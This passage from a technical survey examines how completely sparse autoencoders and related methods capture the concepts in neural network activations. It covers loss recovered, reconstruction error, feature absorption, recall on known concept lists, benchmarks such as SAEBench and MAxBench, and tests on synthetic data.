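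The score has a weakness, because arbitrary directions can also preserve the information. Suppose the activations have 512 dimensions, the list consists of 512 random directions and their 512 opposites, and the threshold is zero. Each pair of scores gives the activation's exact position along one direction, and 512 such positions determine the whole activation. A suitable $g$ can then reconstruct it perfectly, so the list scores 1 without containing any meaningful concepts. Yeh and colleagues suggest that a high score for concepts that make no sense to people may mean that the network relies on concepts that are hard to explain, but it may equally mean that the list has enough directions to preserve the information, whatever they are. Yeh and colleagues remove some of this ambiguity by comparing methods at the same number of concepts.

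### Giving the remainder its own term

Most lists of concepts include no information about the part of the space they leave out. Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, treat that part as an additional concept. They work with the last hidden layer of image classifiers, where a class's logit (the score that the model later converts into a probability) is a weighted sum of the activation's components plus a constant.

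Their method first clusters the activations by looking for groups in which each activation is a combination of a few others. Principal component analysis then finds the main directions of variation within each cluster, and the space spanned by those directions is the concept. All directions at right angles to every concept form the orthogonal complement. An activation $\phi$ divides into one part for each of the $n$ concepts and one for the complement, and so does the class score, where $w$ is the vector of weights for the class:

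$$\phi \cdot w = \sum_{l=1}^{n} \phi^l \cdot w + \phi^{\perp} \cdot w$$

For one photograph of a police van, the concepts cover things like windows, livery and blue lights, and all contribute positively to the score. The complement, which mainly covers the background, contributes negatively.

The paper presents the fact that these parts always add up to the class score as a guarantee of completeness. But the equation holds for any list, including an empty one, since the complement takes whatever the concepts leave. The size of the complement is more informative, and Vielhaben and colleagues measure it with

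$$\eta = 1 - \frac{\lVert w^{\perp}\rVert^2}{\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

where $w^\perp$ is the part of the weight vector that lies in the complement. On a version of the image model ResNet50, their method needed an average of 4.8 concepts to reach a score of 0.5, while one-dimensional concepts from principal component analysis needed 146.7.

This comparison depends on counting concepts rather than dimensions. The 4.8 concepts have an average of 44 dimensions each, or about 212 in total, so they take up more of the space than the 147 single directions. Vielhaben and colleagues acknowledge that adding dimensions trivially raises the score. A random subspace with $k$ of the layer's 2,048 dimensions would have an average score of $k/2048$, or about 0.10 for 212 dimensions. Their concepts score about 0.5, roughly five times as high, but a random subspace with half of the dimensions would also reach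 0.5.

The score also varies widely between models. With five concepts for the class "beach wagon", it was 0.89 for the original ResNet50 and 0.49 for a version with the same architecture but trained differently. The formula uses only the weights, so neither figure reflects how strongly real images activate the complement. In the middle layers of a language model, the output can't be divided exactly in this way because many non-linear steps follow. Vielhaben and colleagues suggest using a linear approximation of the later layers in such cases.

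### Loss recovered

For SAEs on language models, researchers usually replace the activations at one layer with their reconstructions and measure the loss, which is the average of $-\ln p$ over the text, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. Loss recovered puts the result on a scale from deletion to the original model:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

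Suppose the original loss is 2.0, deleting the activations (setting them to zero) raises it to 12.0, and replacing them with the SAE's reconstruction gives 2.2. Loss recovered is $9.8/10 = 98\%$, but the typical probability of the correct token has fallen from 13.5% to 11.1%. If the loss of models in this family is proportional to $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is the computing power used in training, a model with a loss of 2.2 would need only $1.1^{-20}$, or 15%, of the original's training compute.

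The percentage is high because deletion raises the loss so much. SAEs often reconstruct the residual stream, the running sum that passes through all the layers, and setting it to zero removes everything the model has computed up to that point. Deleting the output of a single attention layer may raise the loss much less, for example from 2.0 to 2.1. An SAE for that output that raises the loss to 2.02 would then recover only 80%, even though it increases the loss a tenth as much as the SAE that recovers 98%.

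Gao and colleagues therefore prefer to report the compute needed to train a model with the same loss. Their largest SAE for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to deletion, but GPT-4 with the reconstruction was only as good as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The compute measure is easier to interpret, but it requires knowing how loss depends on compute for the model family, which outside researchers seldom know for a commercial model. The result also covers reconstruction at only one layer, and replacing several layers at once could do more damage.

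Even a good reconstruction may be useless as an explanation if nobody knows what the latents mean. In a stricter test, Gao and colleagues describe each latent by patterns of words that activate it, use the descriptions to predict how active each latent should be, and run the model on a reconstruction from the predicted values. This measures how much of its performance the model keeps when it uses only the information in the descriptions. A poor result could come from missing concepts or from bad descriptions of the ones found.

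Loss recovered also doesn't measure how probability is distributed among the incorrect tokens. Suppose the original model gives 50% to the correct token and 50% to one wrong token, and the reconstruction gives 50% to the correct token, 1% to the same wrong token and 49% to a different one. The loss on this token is unchanged, but the KL divergence is about 2. Gurnee (2024) recommends the KL divergence for this reason in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*. A commenter on the post was less sure, because differences among the wrong tokens may be noise that an SAE doesn't need to reproduce. But a complete account of the model should cover its confident mistakes as much as its correct predictions.

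### Whether SAE errors do more harm than random ones

Gurnee also tested whether SAE errors change the model's output more than random errors of the same size. For each activation in GPT-2 small, he measured the distance between the activation and its SAE reconstruction, and replaced the activation with a random point at the same distance. On 2 million tokens, the SAE reconstructions gave a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as high as the random points did, depending on the layer. For SAEs on attention outputs, the ratio was between 0.9 and 1.7.

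He ruled out several simple explanations. The gap remained when he corrected the length of the reconstructions, so it didn't come from shrinkage. It also remained when he changed only one token in the passage, so it wasn't just errors on different tokens compounding one another. The harm varied widely. Many reconstructions did about as much harm as a typical random point, but many others did far more. The gap did not correlate with how common a token was, but tokens with a large gap at one layer tended to have one at other layers too.

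Replies to the post pointed out that a random point may be too easy a comparison. In a space with 768 dimensions, a random error has on average only 1/768 of its squared length along any given direction. If later layers respond to 50 directions on a token, about 6.5% of a random error's squared length falls within them. An SAE error made up of real concepts would fall mostly within them and do more harm. One commenter saw the result as tentative evidence for SAEs, because an SAE with the correct directions but slightly wrong strengths would make this kind of error. Another suggested that the SAEs were missing some concepts. The result alone doesn't favour either explanation, though they have opposite implications for the completeness of the dictionary.

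Lee and Heimersheim repeated the experiment with a more demanding comparison. They drew two artificial activations, $x_1$ and $x_2$, from a normal distribution with the same average and covariance as real activations, and moved the original activation in the direction $x_1 - x_2$. This concentrates the change in directions where real activations vary. Using the difference between two real activations gave nearly the same result. An earlier study had moved the original activation towards another activation, but this subtracts part of the original, which does extra damage and makes the change too harmful for a fair comparison.

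With the new comparison, SAE errors were generally no longer unusually harmful. At layer 6, they did almost the same harm as the artificial differences, across SAEs with different numbers of active latents. The match was much less consistent at other layers, and Lee and Heimersheim don't explain why.

The new baseline changes what the errors are compared with, but they damage GPT-2's predictions as much as before. If activations are sums of concepts, the difference between two real activations is a mixture of added and removed concepts, so SAE errors at layer 6 do about as much harm as an arbitrary mixture of the same length. The errors are therefore unlikely to be harmless noise, and they could reflect missing concepts, wrong strengths, or both. Both studies date from 2024 and used only GPT-2 small, but the nonlinear error that Engels and colleagues measured in larger models wasn't harmless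 either.

### Keeping the error during an edit

Reconstruction errors can also distort experiments on the concepts that an SAE has found. To test what a latent does, researchers change its value and watch the output. If they feed the model the edited reconstruction, the result combines the effect of the edit with the effect of losing everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe the standard remedy, which is to calculate the error $e = x - \hat{x}$ before the edit and add it back afterwards:

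$$x' = b + Dz' + e = x + D(z' - z)$$

Here $D$ is the matrix of latent directions, $z$ contains the original latent values, and $z'$ contains the edited ones. If $z' = z$, then $x'$ is exactly the original activation, so any effect on the output must come from the change in the latents.

In an invented example, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 80%. Replacing the model's activations with their reconstruction lowers this to 62%, and also switching off the latent for France lowers it to 57%. Comparing 57% with the original 80% would attribute a drop of 23 percentage points to the latent, although most of the drop comes from the poor reconstruction. With the error added back, switching off the latent lowers the probability from 80% to 74%, so the latent's effect is six points.

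This doesn't make the edit a complete test of the concept. If the SAE captures only part of what the model represents about France, the rest is in the error and still influences the output. The six points are the latent's effect, and the concept's effect may be larger. Lamsiyah and colleagues also warn that the edited activation may be unlike any the model would produce naturally.

Researchers who trace a whole computation treat the error in a similar way. A circuit or attribution graph has nodes for the active latents at different layers and edges for their estimated effects on one another. Adding a node for the reconstruction error at each position keeps the unexplained part in the graph. A simple version of the calculation uses the gradient of some output quantity $m$, such as the difference between the logits of two answers. The estimated contributions are

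$$\text{latent } i:\ z_i\,(d_i \cdot \nabla_x m), \qquad \text{error}:\ e \cdot \nabla_x m$$

If three latents contribute 2.0, 1.0 and −0.5 and the error contributes 1.5, then, ignoring signs, the error's share of the total influence is $1.5/5.0 = 30\%$. The share could be this high even if the SAE explains 95% of the variance, because the gradient gives more weight to directions that affect the answer. The share is specific to one prompt and one output, so a low share for a question about capital cities doesn't imply a low share for a question about arithmetic.

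Missing concepts can also go unnoticed if their effects cancel within the error node. If the SAE lacks two concepts, one contributing 3 to the answer and the other −3, the node's contribution is zero and the graph appears to explain everything. If the effects simply add up, removing the whole error wouldn't reveal the problem either. Repeating the calculation on prompts where only one of the two concepts is likely to be present would help. Even when its contribution is large, the error node has no description, so tracing a path back to it shows where the explanation stops but not which concept is missing.

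### Models with an unexplained branch built in

An SAE tries to explain a model that already exists. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, instead train a model whose last step consists of an explained part and a remainder. Their design, PRISM, has ordinary layers up to the final activation $x$. It then compares $x$ with a set of learned vectors called prototypes, keeps the $k$ most similar, and adds them up in proportion to their similarity $a_i$. What they fail to reproduce is the residual $r$ (a different thing from the residual stream). Multiplying by the output matrix $W$ gives the logits:

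$$Wx = \sum_{i \in \text{active}} a_i\,W p_i + W r$$

Each prototype $p_i$ therefore favours a fixed set of next tokens. One responds to contexts such as "emergency computed tomography (CT) or magnetic resonance" and favours "imaging" and "scanning". Training penalises the size of the residual. It also pulls the prototypes towards real activations, so researchers can look up the training text closest to each one.

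Because the two parts add up, removing either one directly tests its importance. Ley and colleagues did this with 124-million-parameter models they had trained on simple children's stories. With 1,024 prototypes, 16 of them active per token, the loss was 1.25. It rose by 8.08 without the prototypes and by 0.64 without the residual. They conclude that the prototypes contribute much more to the predictions than the residual does, which is right as a comparison between the two. Measured against the model without prototypes, the prototypes alone recover 92% of the loss. But an increase of 0.64 still cuts the typical probability of the correct token almost in half.

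The number of active prototypes had much more effect on this result than the total number. These are the figures for 1,024 prototypes:

| Active prototypes | Residual share | Loss increase without residual | Weighted rank of correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16.0% | 0.951 | 5.3 |
| 16 | 14.7% | 0.636 | 15.4 |
| 32 | 13.0% | 0.364 | 44.3 |
| 64 | 11.8% | 0.196 | 43.1 |

Going from 8 to 64 active prototypes cut the residual's share by about a quarter, but cut the harm from removing it by four fifths. The prototypes also became vaguer. The last column measures how specific they are by the correct token's rank among the tokens they favour, where lower is better. In one story about a dragon, the main prototype favoured words like "dragon", "knight" and "sword" when 8 were active, and words like "story", "bird" and "and" when 16 were. With 16 active, quadrupling the total number of prototypes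 to 4,096 lowered the harm from removing the residual only from 0.636 to 0.569.

In PRISM, which Ley and colleagues trained with prototypes from scratch, the prototypes accounted for 94% of the support for the correct token. When they added prototypes to an ordinary model after training, the share was 60% to 72%. They also trained ordinary SAEs on the final activations of both kinds of model. The SAEs' relative error was about nine times as high for the ordinary model as for PRISM (0.351 against 0.038), but the increase in loss was less than twice as high (0.470 against 0.262).

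Ley and colleagues scaled the design up to 1.6 billion parameters, where the residual's reconstruction error was between 0.06 and 0.08. This error alone doesn't show that the larger models could do without the residual, because the results on children's stories show that even a modest residual can matter a great deal. After training on 10 billion tokens, the 1.6-billion-parameter PRISM predicted text slightly worse than an ordinary model on one data set and clearly worse on another, though its average on standard benchmarks was within 2.5 percentage points of the ordinary model's on both.

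The residual in PRISM measures only what the prototypes leave out of the final activation. The earlier layers, up to 48 in the largest model, are ordinary transformer layers. A prediction could have no residual and still depend on concepts in those layers that no prototype describes.

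## Checking for concepts the model is known to have

Reconstruction error and lost performance show that a method has missed something, but not what. Researchers can instead check how many of the concepts they know the model has are found by the method. This measures recall and shows which of these concepts the method missed.

### From a closed list to a recall figure

To run the check, researchers choose a closed list of concepts, confirm that the model knows each one, decide what will count as a match, search the discovered concepts for each item, and report recall with an interval. A closed list, such as the chemical elements or the countries of Africa, has a fixed membership, which prevents researchers from picking concepts they have already seen in the dictionary.

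Templeton and colleagues did most of this check in 2024, using the London boroughs. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of them when asked and name tens of streets in many of them. This confirms that the model knows the boroughs, but not that it represents each one at the layer the dictionary covers. A linear classifier trained on that layer's activations could test whether it does.

To search for a concept, they gave the model a short phrase naming it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents most active on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote an explanation of each latent from the texts that activate it. A person then judged whether any explanation specifically identified the concept, or part of it, as the most important thing the latent responds to. An explanation that mentioned mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman would fail, while one with "especially"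 instead of "such as" would just pass.

A search of the largest dictionary, which had 34 million latents, found latents for about 60% of London's 32 boroughs, or about 19. Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval of 42% to 74%. Since the search covered every borough, the interval matters only if the boroughs stand for a wider class, such as well-known districts of large cities, and it assumes that they are a random sample of that class. Estimating a recall of 60% to within five percentage points would require about 370 concepts.

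The search could have missed some latents because it covered only the top five of the up to 300 or so active on a typical token. A borough would count as missing if its latent ranked below fifth or had a vague explanation. The search may also have counted too many boroughs as found, because it accepted latents for part of a concept. For example, a latent for one street market in Camden might count as a latent for Camden.

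A numerical threshold leaves less to the rater's judgement. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, score a latent against a concept by combining two shares. One is its precision $p$, the share of the texts activating the latent that contain the concept. The other is the share $r$ of texts containing the concept that activate the latent. The combined score is

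$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p + r}$$

Suppose there are 3,200 test sentences, 100 about each borough. A latent for London boroughs in general fires on all of them, so for Camden $r$ is 1 but $p$ is 1/32, and $F_1$ is 0.06. A latent that fires on 90 of the Camden sentences and 10 others has an $F_1$ of 0.90. Only the second latent would pass a threshold of 0.8.

Researchers should set the threshold before they search, so that they can't lower it until the recall looks good. They should also pick the best latent for each concept using one half of the sentences and score it on the other half, because the best of 12 million candidates will usually score higher on the sentences used to select it than on new ones.

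### How frequency predicts what a dictionary contains

Whether a dictionary has a latent for a concept depends strongly on how often the concept appears in text. Templeton and colleagues measured this with elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, using 100 to 200 concepts of each kind. They chose concepts with a single, mostly unambiguous name and counted how often the name appeared in text similar to the SAE's training data. (The count is still too high for some, such as the element lead.)

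In all four categories, larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts, and for a given dictionary the frequency needed was similar across categories. A concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent at a frequency slightly below the value in the last column, which is one divided by the number of the dictionary's latents that ever activated.

| Dictionary size | Latents that activated | Approximate frequency for an even chance |
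|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4 million | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 12 million | 1 in 12 million tokens |

A concept that occurs once in 5 million tokens would therefore probably have a latent only in the largest dictionary. Increasing the dictionary eightfold, from 4 million to 34 million latents, lowered the frequency threshold only about fourfold, because so many of the additional latents never activated. Templeton and colleagues estimate that a concept found once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion active latents. If 65% of the latents were again inactive, the dictionary would need almost three billion in total.

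The number of active latents in the largest dictionary is uncertain because the count comes from a sample of only ten million tokens. If a concept occurs at an average of one token in 12 million, independently of where else it occurs, there is a 43% chance that a sample of this size won't contain it. Some of the latents that seemed inactive may therefore represent rare concepts.

It is also unclear whether the SAE misses some rare concepts because it saw too few examples of them or because Claude 3 Sonnet itself represents them less distinctly. The SAE's training text was very similar to the model's, so a concept that was rare in one was rare in both. Training another SAE on text that mentions these concepts more often would help to distinguish the two explanations.

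Recall depends on how frequent a concept is, so recall on one list is a poor guide to recall on a list of rarer items. A dictionary might have latents for almost every country but almost no villages. Reporting recall separately for common and rare items shows where the dictionary starts to miss concepts, which a single average would hide.

### Concepts spread over several latents

A search for dedicated latents can miss information that the dictionary contains. Suppose five latents each fire on half of the 32 boroughs, and each borough has a different one of the 32 possible on-off combinations. The recall for dedicated latents would be zero, but a linear classifier that used all five latents could pick out any borough.

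In *SAEBench*, a collection of tests for SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) check for known concepts with sparse probing. For each concept, they find the $k$ latents whose average activity differs most between texts with and without the concept. They then train a linear classifier on those latents alone and test it on new texts. If accuracy is poor with one latent but good with five, the concept is probably spread over several latents.

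They did this with one, two and five latents on 35 tasks, which included identifying the language of a text, the topic of a news article and the profession of a person described in a biography. The scores were too close to tell most SAEs apart. All the SAEs did much better than classifiers given the same number of individual components of the activation, which scored 0.65 on the middle layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B.

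A classifier can detect a concept well from some of a dictionary's latents even if other latents also contain information about it. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also test what remains after deleting latents. In one version, they train a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it partly relies on gender. They then set the latents most related to gender to zero. If those latents contain all the information about gender and little else, the classifier should get better at recognizing professions in a balanced set of people.

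For most SAE designs, deleting a fixed number of latents worked less well as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. The decline persisted when Karvonen and colleagues accounted for the deleted latents being a smaller share of the larger dictionary. They suggest that larger dictionaries may divide concepts among more latents. For example, Templeton and colleagues' smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, their middle one had two, and their largest had eleven more specific ones.

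### Latents with exceptions: absorption

A latent can also appear to represent a whole concept but fail to activate on some of its instances. For example, a latent for words that start with S may not activate on "short" because the SAE has added the "starts with S" direction to the latent for "short". The reconstruction is just as good, with one fewer active latent. The same can happen wherever one concept implies another, as being a pig implies being a mammal, or being in India implies being in Asia.

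The exceptions are hard to predict. Karvonen and colleagues describe a hypothetical latent that fires on 95% of tokens starting with S but not on an arbitrary 5%. If it fires on nothing else, its $F_1$ score is 0.97, so it would pass almost any matching threshold. Looking at the texts that activate it most strongly wouldn't reveal the exceptions either, since all of them would contain words that start with S.

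First letters make a good test because the right answer is known for every token made of English letters. To measure absorption, SAEBench first trains a linear classifier for each letter on the original activations, which gives a direction $q$ for a concept such as "starts with S". Sparse probing then finds the main latent for that letter. If adding another latent raises the $F_1$ score by more than 0.03, it also counts as a main latent, so a concept that has only split between two latents doesn't count as absorbed.

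The test only uses tokens that the classifier gets right, since an SAE can't be expected to find information that isn't there. For each token, it compares how much the main latents and the other latents contribute along $q$:

$$M = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{main}} z_i\,(d_i \cdot q), \qquad A = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{absorbing}} z_i\,(d_i \cdot q), \qquad \text{absorption} = \frac{A}{A + M}$$

The absorbing latents are the latents outside the main group that contribute positively. If the main latents account for the activation's full length along $q$, the score is zero.

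For example, suppose the activations for "sand" and "short" both have a length of 10 along $q$. On "sand", the main latent contributes all 10, so the score is 0. On "short", it contributes 2 and the latent for "short" contributes 6, so the score is 0.75. If five of every 100 words starting with S score 0.75 and the rest score 0, the average score is 3.75%.

This measure counts partial absorption, where the main latent still fires but too weakly, and cases where several latents share the absorbed part. However, the published settings place no minimum on how closely an absorbing latent must match $q$ or how much it must contribute, so the score may include small accidental overlaps from unrelated latents. It is more useful for comparing SAEs than for estimating the share of words on which a latent fails.

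Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and the smaller Pythia-160M. Absorption got worse with larger dictionaries and better with more active latents per token. Dictionary size had the least effect on Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones so that the broad latents must reconstruct activations without the more specific ones. Matryoshka SAEs also had the best absorption scores, but their reconstructions preserved the model's predictions slightly less well than those of the best designs.

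A larger dictionary is more likely to contain a latent for a rare borough, but its latent for "place in London" may fail to activate on more places in London. The latent probably misses common places most often, because more frequent concepts are more likely to have latents of their own. A check of a broad concept should therefore include its best-known instances as well as a random sample.

The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs in the gender-deletion test disappeared on Pythia-160M, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to the smaller model's weaker representations of concepts such as gender. This is another reason to confirm that a model represents a concept before concluding that the dictionary missed it.

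### Comparison with dictionaries built from known concepts

Makelov and colleagues avoid matching concepts to individual latents. They build a second dictionary from concepts known to be relevant to a task and compare how well the two dictionaries work. In their task, the model is given unfinished sentences such as "When Anna and Paul arrived, Paul handed a letter to", which it should complete with "Anna". They study GPT-2 Small because earlier research had identified which parts of that model perform the task and what information those parts use.

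Three facts describe each sentence: the name of the recipient, the name of the giver, and which name comes first. The vector for each value is the average activation over sentences with that value minus the overall average. For Anna as the recipient, this is

$$u_{\text{recipient}=\text{Anna}} = \mathbb{E}[x \mid \text{recipient}=\text{Anna}] - \mathbb{E}[x]$$

Adding the three relevant vectors to the overall average gives a reconstruction of the activation. If a linear classifier couldn't detect one of the facts in the activations, the vectors for that fact would approach zero as the amount of data grew. This gives some protection against including a concept that the model doesn't represent at that point.

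Makelov and colleagues then test both kinds of dictionary in the same way. They replace activations with reconstructions to see whether the model still prefers the right name, and they keep only the average activation and the reconstruction error to see whether that preference disappears. They also edit one fact, such as the recipient's name, to see whether the answer changes to match. An SAE can do well on these tests even if its latents don't correspond one-to-one with the names.

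The comparison shows how much of an SAE's shortfall is avoidable. Suppose the SAE's reconstructions preserve 80% of the model's preference for the right name. If the supervised dictionary preserves 99%, the SAE has missed much of what a sum of known concepts can capture. If the supervised dictionary preserves only 83%, most of the loss may come from treating the activation as a sum of concepts, or from choosing the wrong concepts.

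SAEs trained on ordinary web text and on the task's own sentences both contained interpretable latents for the task. Some newer designs trained on the task's sentences could be used to edit the facts about as well as the supervised dictionary. This is encouraging, but almost nothing varied in those sentences except the names and their order, so the concepts were much easier to find than they would be for a general-purpose SAE.

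The supervised dictionary also depends on having the right concepts. Makelov and colleagues found that the choice of facts was crucial, and that some sets did not approximate the activations well. Finding a suitable set can take considerable work for each new task. Few tasks in current models have as detailed an explanation as this one in GPT-2.

### How much of one concept a method captures

A match for "animal" may cover mammals but leave out reptiles. *MAxBench* tests for such gaps in six broad concepts: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days of the week and years. It compares ten methods on four models: Gemma-3-1B, Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.5-4B.

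Most of the methods use examples of the concept to find the region of activation space that contains it. Only the SAE and the mixture of factor analyzers (MFA) learn from general text without labels for the concept, and even for these, labelled examples determine which latents or which region to use. The benchmark therefore tests how well a method can represent a concept chosen in advance, not whether the method would find that concept without labelled examples.

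The test draws random points from the region a method has found. For each point $s$, it moves the model's activation $h$ part of the way there:

$$h' = (1-\alpha)h + \alpha s$$

The model then responds to a prompt unrelated to the concept. There are 30 points for each of five prompts, and another language model judges the 150 responses.

Exclusivity means that the region contains only the intended concept. The judge gives each response 0 if the concept is absent, 1 if it appears unnaturally or in the wrong sense, and 2 if it appears clearly and correctly. Completeness means that the region contains the whole concept. To measure it, a language model lists all the animals in the responses, for instance, and sorts them into categories such as mammals and birds. If $\pi_j$ is the share of mentions that go to animal $j$, the diversity of the animals is their entropy,

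$$H = -\sum_j \pi_j \ln \pi_j$$

scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The diversity of the categories is calculated in the same way, and the two add up to a completeness score between 0 and 2. For days and years, which have no categories, the score is twice the diversity of the instances. If the responses mention only Monday and Tuesday, equally often, and the maximum is an even spread over seven days, the score is $2\ln 2/\ln 7 = 0.71$.

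The overall score is the harmonic mean of exclusivity, completeness, fluency and how well the response follows the prompt. One poor score lowers it a lot. Three scores of 2 and one of 0.5 give 1.14, compared with an ordinary average of 1.63. These are the overall scores for some of the methods, averaged over concepts, with a prompt that simply asks for the concept as a baseline:

| Model | Prompting | Differences between instances | Factor analysis | MFA, best region | SAE, best latents | Single direction |
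|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.98 | 1.59 | 1.58 | 1.40 | 0.99 | 1.04 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.75 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0.92 | 1.25 | 1.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.71 | 1.22 | 1.23 | 0.84 | 1.12 | 1.10 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 1.61 | 1.26 | 1.25 | 1.30 | 0.89 | 0.74 |

No method consistently beat prompting, which scored highest on the three larger models. Prompting did poorly on Gemma-3-1B mainly because the model often left out the concept it was asked to include. Prompting's success on the larger models shows that they can produce a wide range of instances when asked. A method that scores lower on completeness therefore misses some of what the model can express, although some of the difference may come from disrupting the model's activations.

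The best methods after prompting describe a concept as a centre plus a few directions of variation. Much of their advantage comes from the centre, since moving it from the average of the concept's activations to the origin lowered scores in all four models. The SAE had no such centre because the benchmark sampled using only the directions of its latents, so its low score may partly reflect how the benchmark turned latents into a region rather than which concepts its dictionary contains.

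The separate scores support this. On Gemma-3-27B, the SAE's completeness was 1.42, about the same as the 1.35 to 1.41 of the methods with centres, but its exclusivity was only 0.96, compared with 1.18 to 1.34 for those methods. Its points often didn't produce the concept, but the instances they did produce were varied.

The benchmark also withholds some instances, or a whole category such as reptiles, when it fits or selects a representation. A method that has captured the concept should produce instances that weren't among its examples. For all four concepts tested on Gemma-3-27B, the SAE produced more of these new instances than any other method, including 57 for animals. But on Gemma-3-1B, it produced 36 new animals, while factor analysis produced 72. A general dictionary can therefore cover parts of a concept that the labelled examples leave out, though not consistently across models.

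For days of the week, the benchmark also included a method that fits a curve through the average activation for each day. This method scored 1.93 on Gemma-3-27B, compared with 1.87 for prompting, but prompting did better on Llama and Qwen. Fitting the curve without some of the days lowered the method's score on all three models. The method works best when someone already knows every instance, which limits its use for discovery.

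These results come from one layer per model and rely on a language model as judge. Some instances may also be missing because the model being studied doesn't know them. In sentences that should end with an animal's name, Gemma-3-1B had the right animal among its top five predictions 71% of the time, compared with 94% for Gemma-3-27B.

### An agent that searches for concepts

A more open-ended test is to have a method name the concepts in a text, then compare its answers with a list written by people. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) used this test to compare an SAE with HARP, an agent that searches a database of 26 million activations from Gemma-2-9B, each stored with its surrounding text.

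Given a new activation, but not the text that produced it, HARP looks up the most similar activations and reads their texts to find a common theme. It averages the relevant activations to get a direction for that theme, removes this direction from the original activation, and searches again with what is left. If the same theme comes back, the direction didn't capture it fully, and the agent can try a better direction or several at once. Otherwise, it goes on to the next concept.

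The test used 200 summaries of bills from the US Congress and 200 short Wikipedia passages, with human-written concepts for each. Balasubramanian and Feizi averaged the activations over each text and took the five main concepts from each method. They then used a language model to judge how many of the human-written concepts these five covered, a form of recall that they call coverage.

HARP did better than the SAE on both sets of texts. Balasubramanian and Feizi report a 1.9-fold gain over the SAE and a 1.6-fold gain over an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. They don't specify which texts these figures refer to. HARP needed no training, and its database came from only about 3,900 documents, so it is a serious alternative for finding the main topics of a passage.

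The result is weaker evidence about what the SAE's dictionary lacks. The SAE had 131,000 latents, but its answers also depended on published labels, a formula that favoured rarely active latents, and a small language model that condensed the labels into five concepts. A relevant latent could be lost at any of these stages. The averaged activations were also unlike the single-token activations that SAEs are normally trained on. HARP had a further advantage on the bills. Its database initially contained too little legal text, and it performed well only after Balasubramanian and Feizi added more, which they couldn't do for the SAE without retraining it.

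A second experiment tested latents more directly, using ten concepts that were each defined by the label of an SAE latent. It measured how often a text with the concept scored higher than one without it. The rate was 70% for the latent itself and 89% for a direction that HARP built from contrasting sentences, compared with 50% for guessing. When the texts without the concept were on closely related subjects, the rates were 69% and 86%. The latents were therefore poor detectors of the concepts in their own labels, so a suitable label in a dictionary isn't enough to count a concept as found.

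### Concepts nobody thought to list

Someone has to name the concepts before any of these tests can be run. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their supervised tests cover only concepts with reliable labels, which are a small part of what a language model represents. These concepts are also unlikely to be typical. Countries and animals, for example, have common names and clear boundaries, which makes them easier to list and probably easier to recognize in a dictionary.

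A method can have high recall on a list of known concepts and still miss most or all of the model's other concepts. Suppose a model has 10,000 concepts and people could list 1,000 of them. A method that finds 900 of those has 90% recall on the list. Its recall over all the model's concepts could be anywhere from 9%, if it finds none of the others, to 99%, if it finds them all.

Researchers can extend the list with concepts from another discovery method. For example, they might find a cluster of words that come just before a closing bracket, then look for that concept in an SAE. This adds some concepts that nobody would have thought to name, but it still leaves out any that both methods miss.

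## Testing methods on data with known concepts and against random controls

Researchers can build artificial activations from a dictionary of their own, train an SAE on them, and measure how much of the original dictionary it finds. This lets them check for every concept in the dictionary, whereas in a language model they can check only for concepts that someone has thought to name.

### How researchers build and score artificial activations

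Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, begin with $m$ random directions $f_i$, each of length one, which serve as the true concepts. An artificial activation is the sum

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{m} b_i\, c_i\, f_i$$

where $b_i$ is 1 if concept $i$ is present and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is its strength. The researchers decide how often each concept occurs. The SAE receives only the activations $x$.

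To score the result, they compare each true direction with every latent's direction $d_j$ and keep the highest cosine similarity:

$$\text{recovery}(f_i) = \max_j \frac{f_i \cdot d_j}{\lVert f_i\rVert\,\lVert d_j\rVert}$$

A concept scores 1 if a latent points in exactly its direction, and it might count as recovered if it scores above 0.8. In 100 dimensions, the closest of 3,200 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with the concept's direction, so an SAE that averaged 0.35 across all concepts would have done no better than chance.

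This score also lets one latent count for several concepts. If two true directions have a cosine of 0.6 with each other, a latent halfway between them has a cosine of 0.89 with both, and both count as recovered even though the SAE doesn't separate them. Some studies therefore pair each latent with at most one concept and average the cosines of the best possible pairing.

### 3,200 concepts in 100 dimensions

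Korznikov and colleagues used data with 3,200 concepts in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 present at a time. They gave the SAEs 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones to match the data. In one version of the data, every concept was equally common. In the other, frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 activations to 1 in 316,000, to imitate the long tail of rare concepts in real models.

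The tests covered TopK, Matryoshka, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs. BatchTopK limits the total number of active latents across a batch of activations, so some activations can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent.

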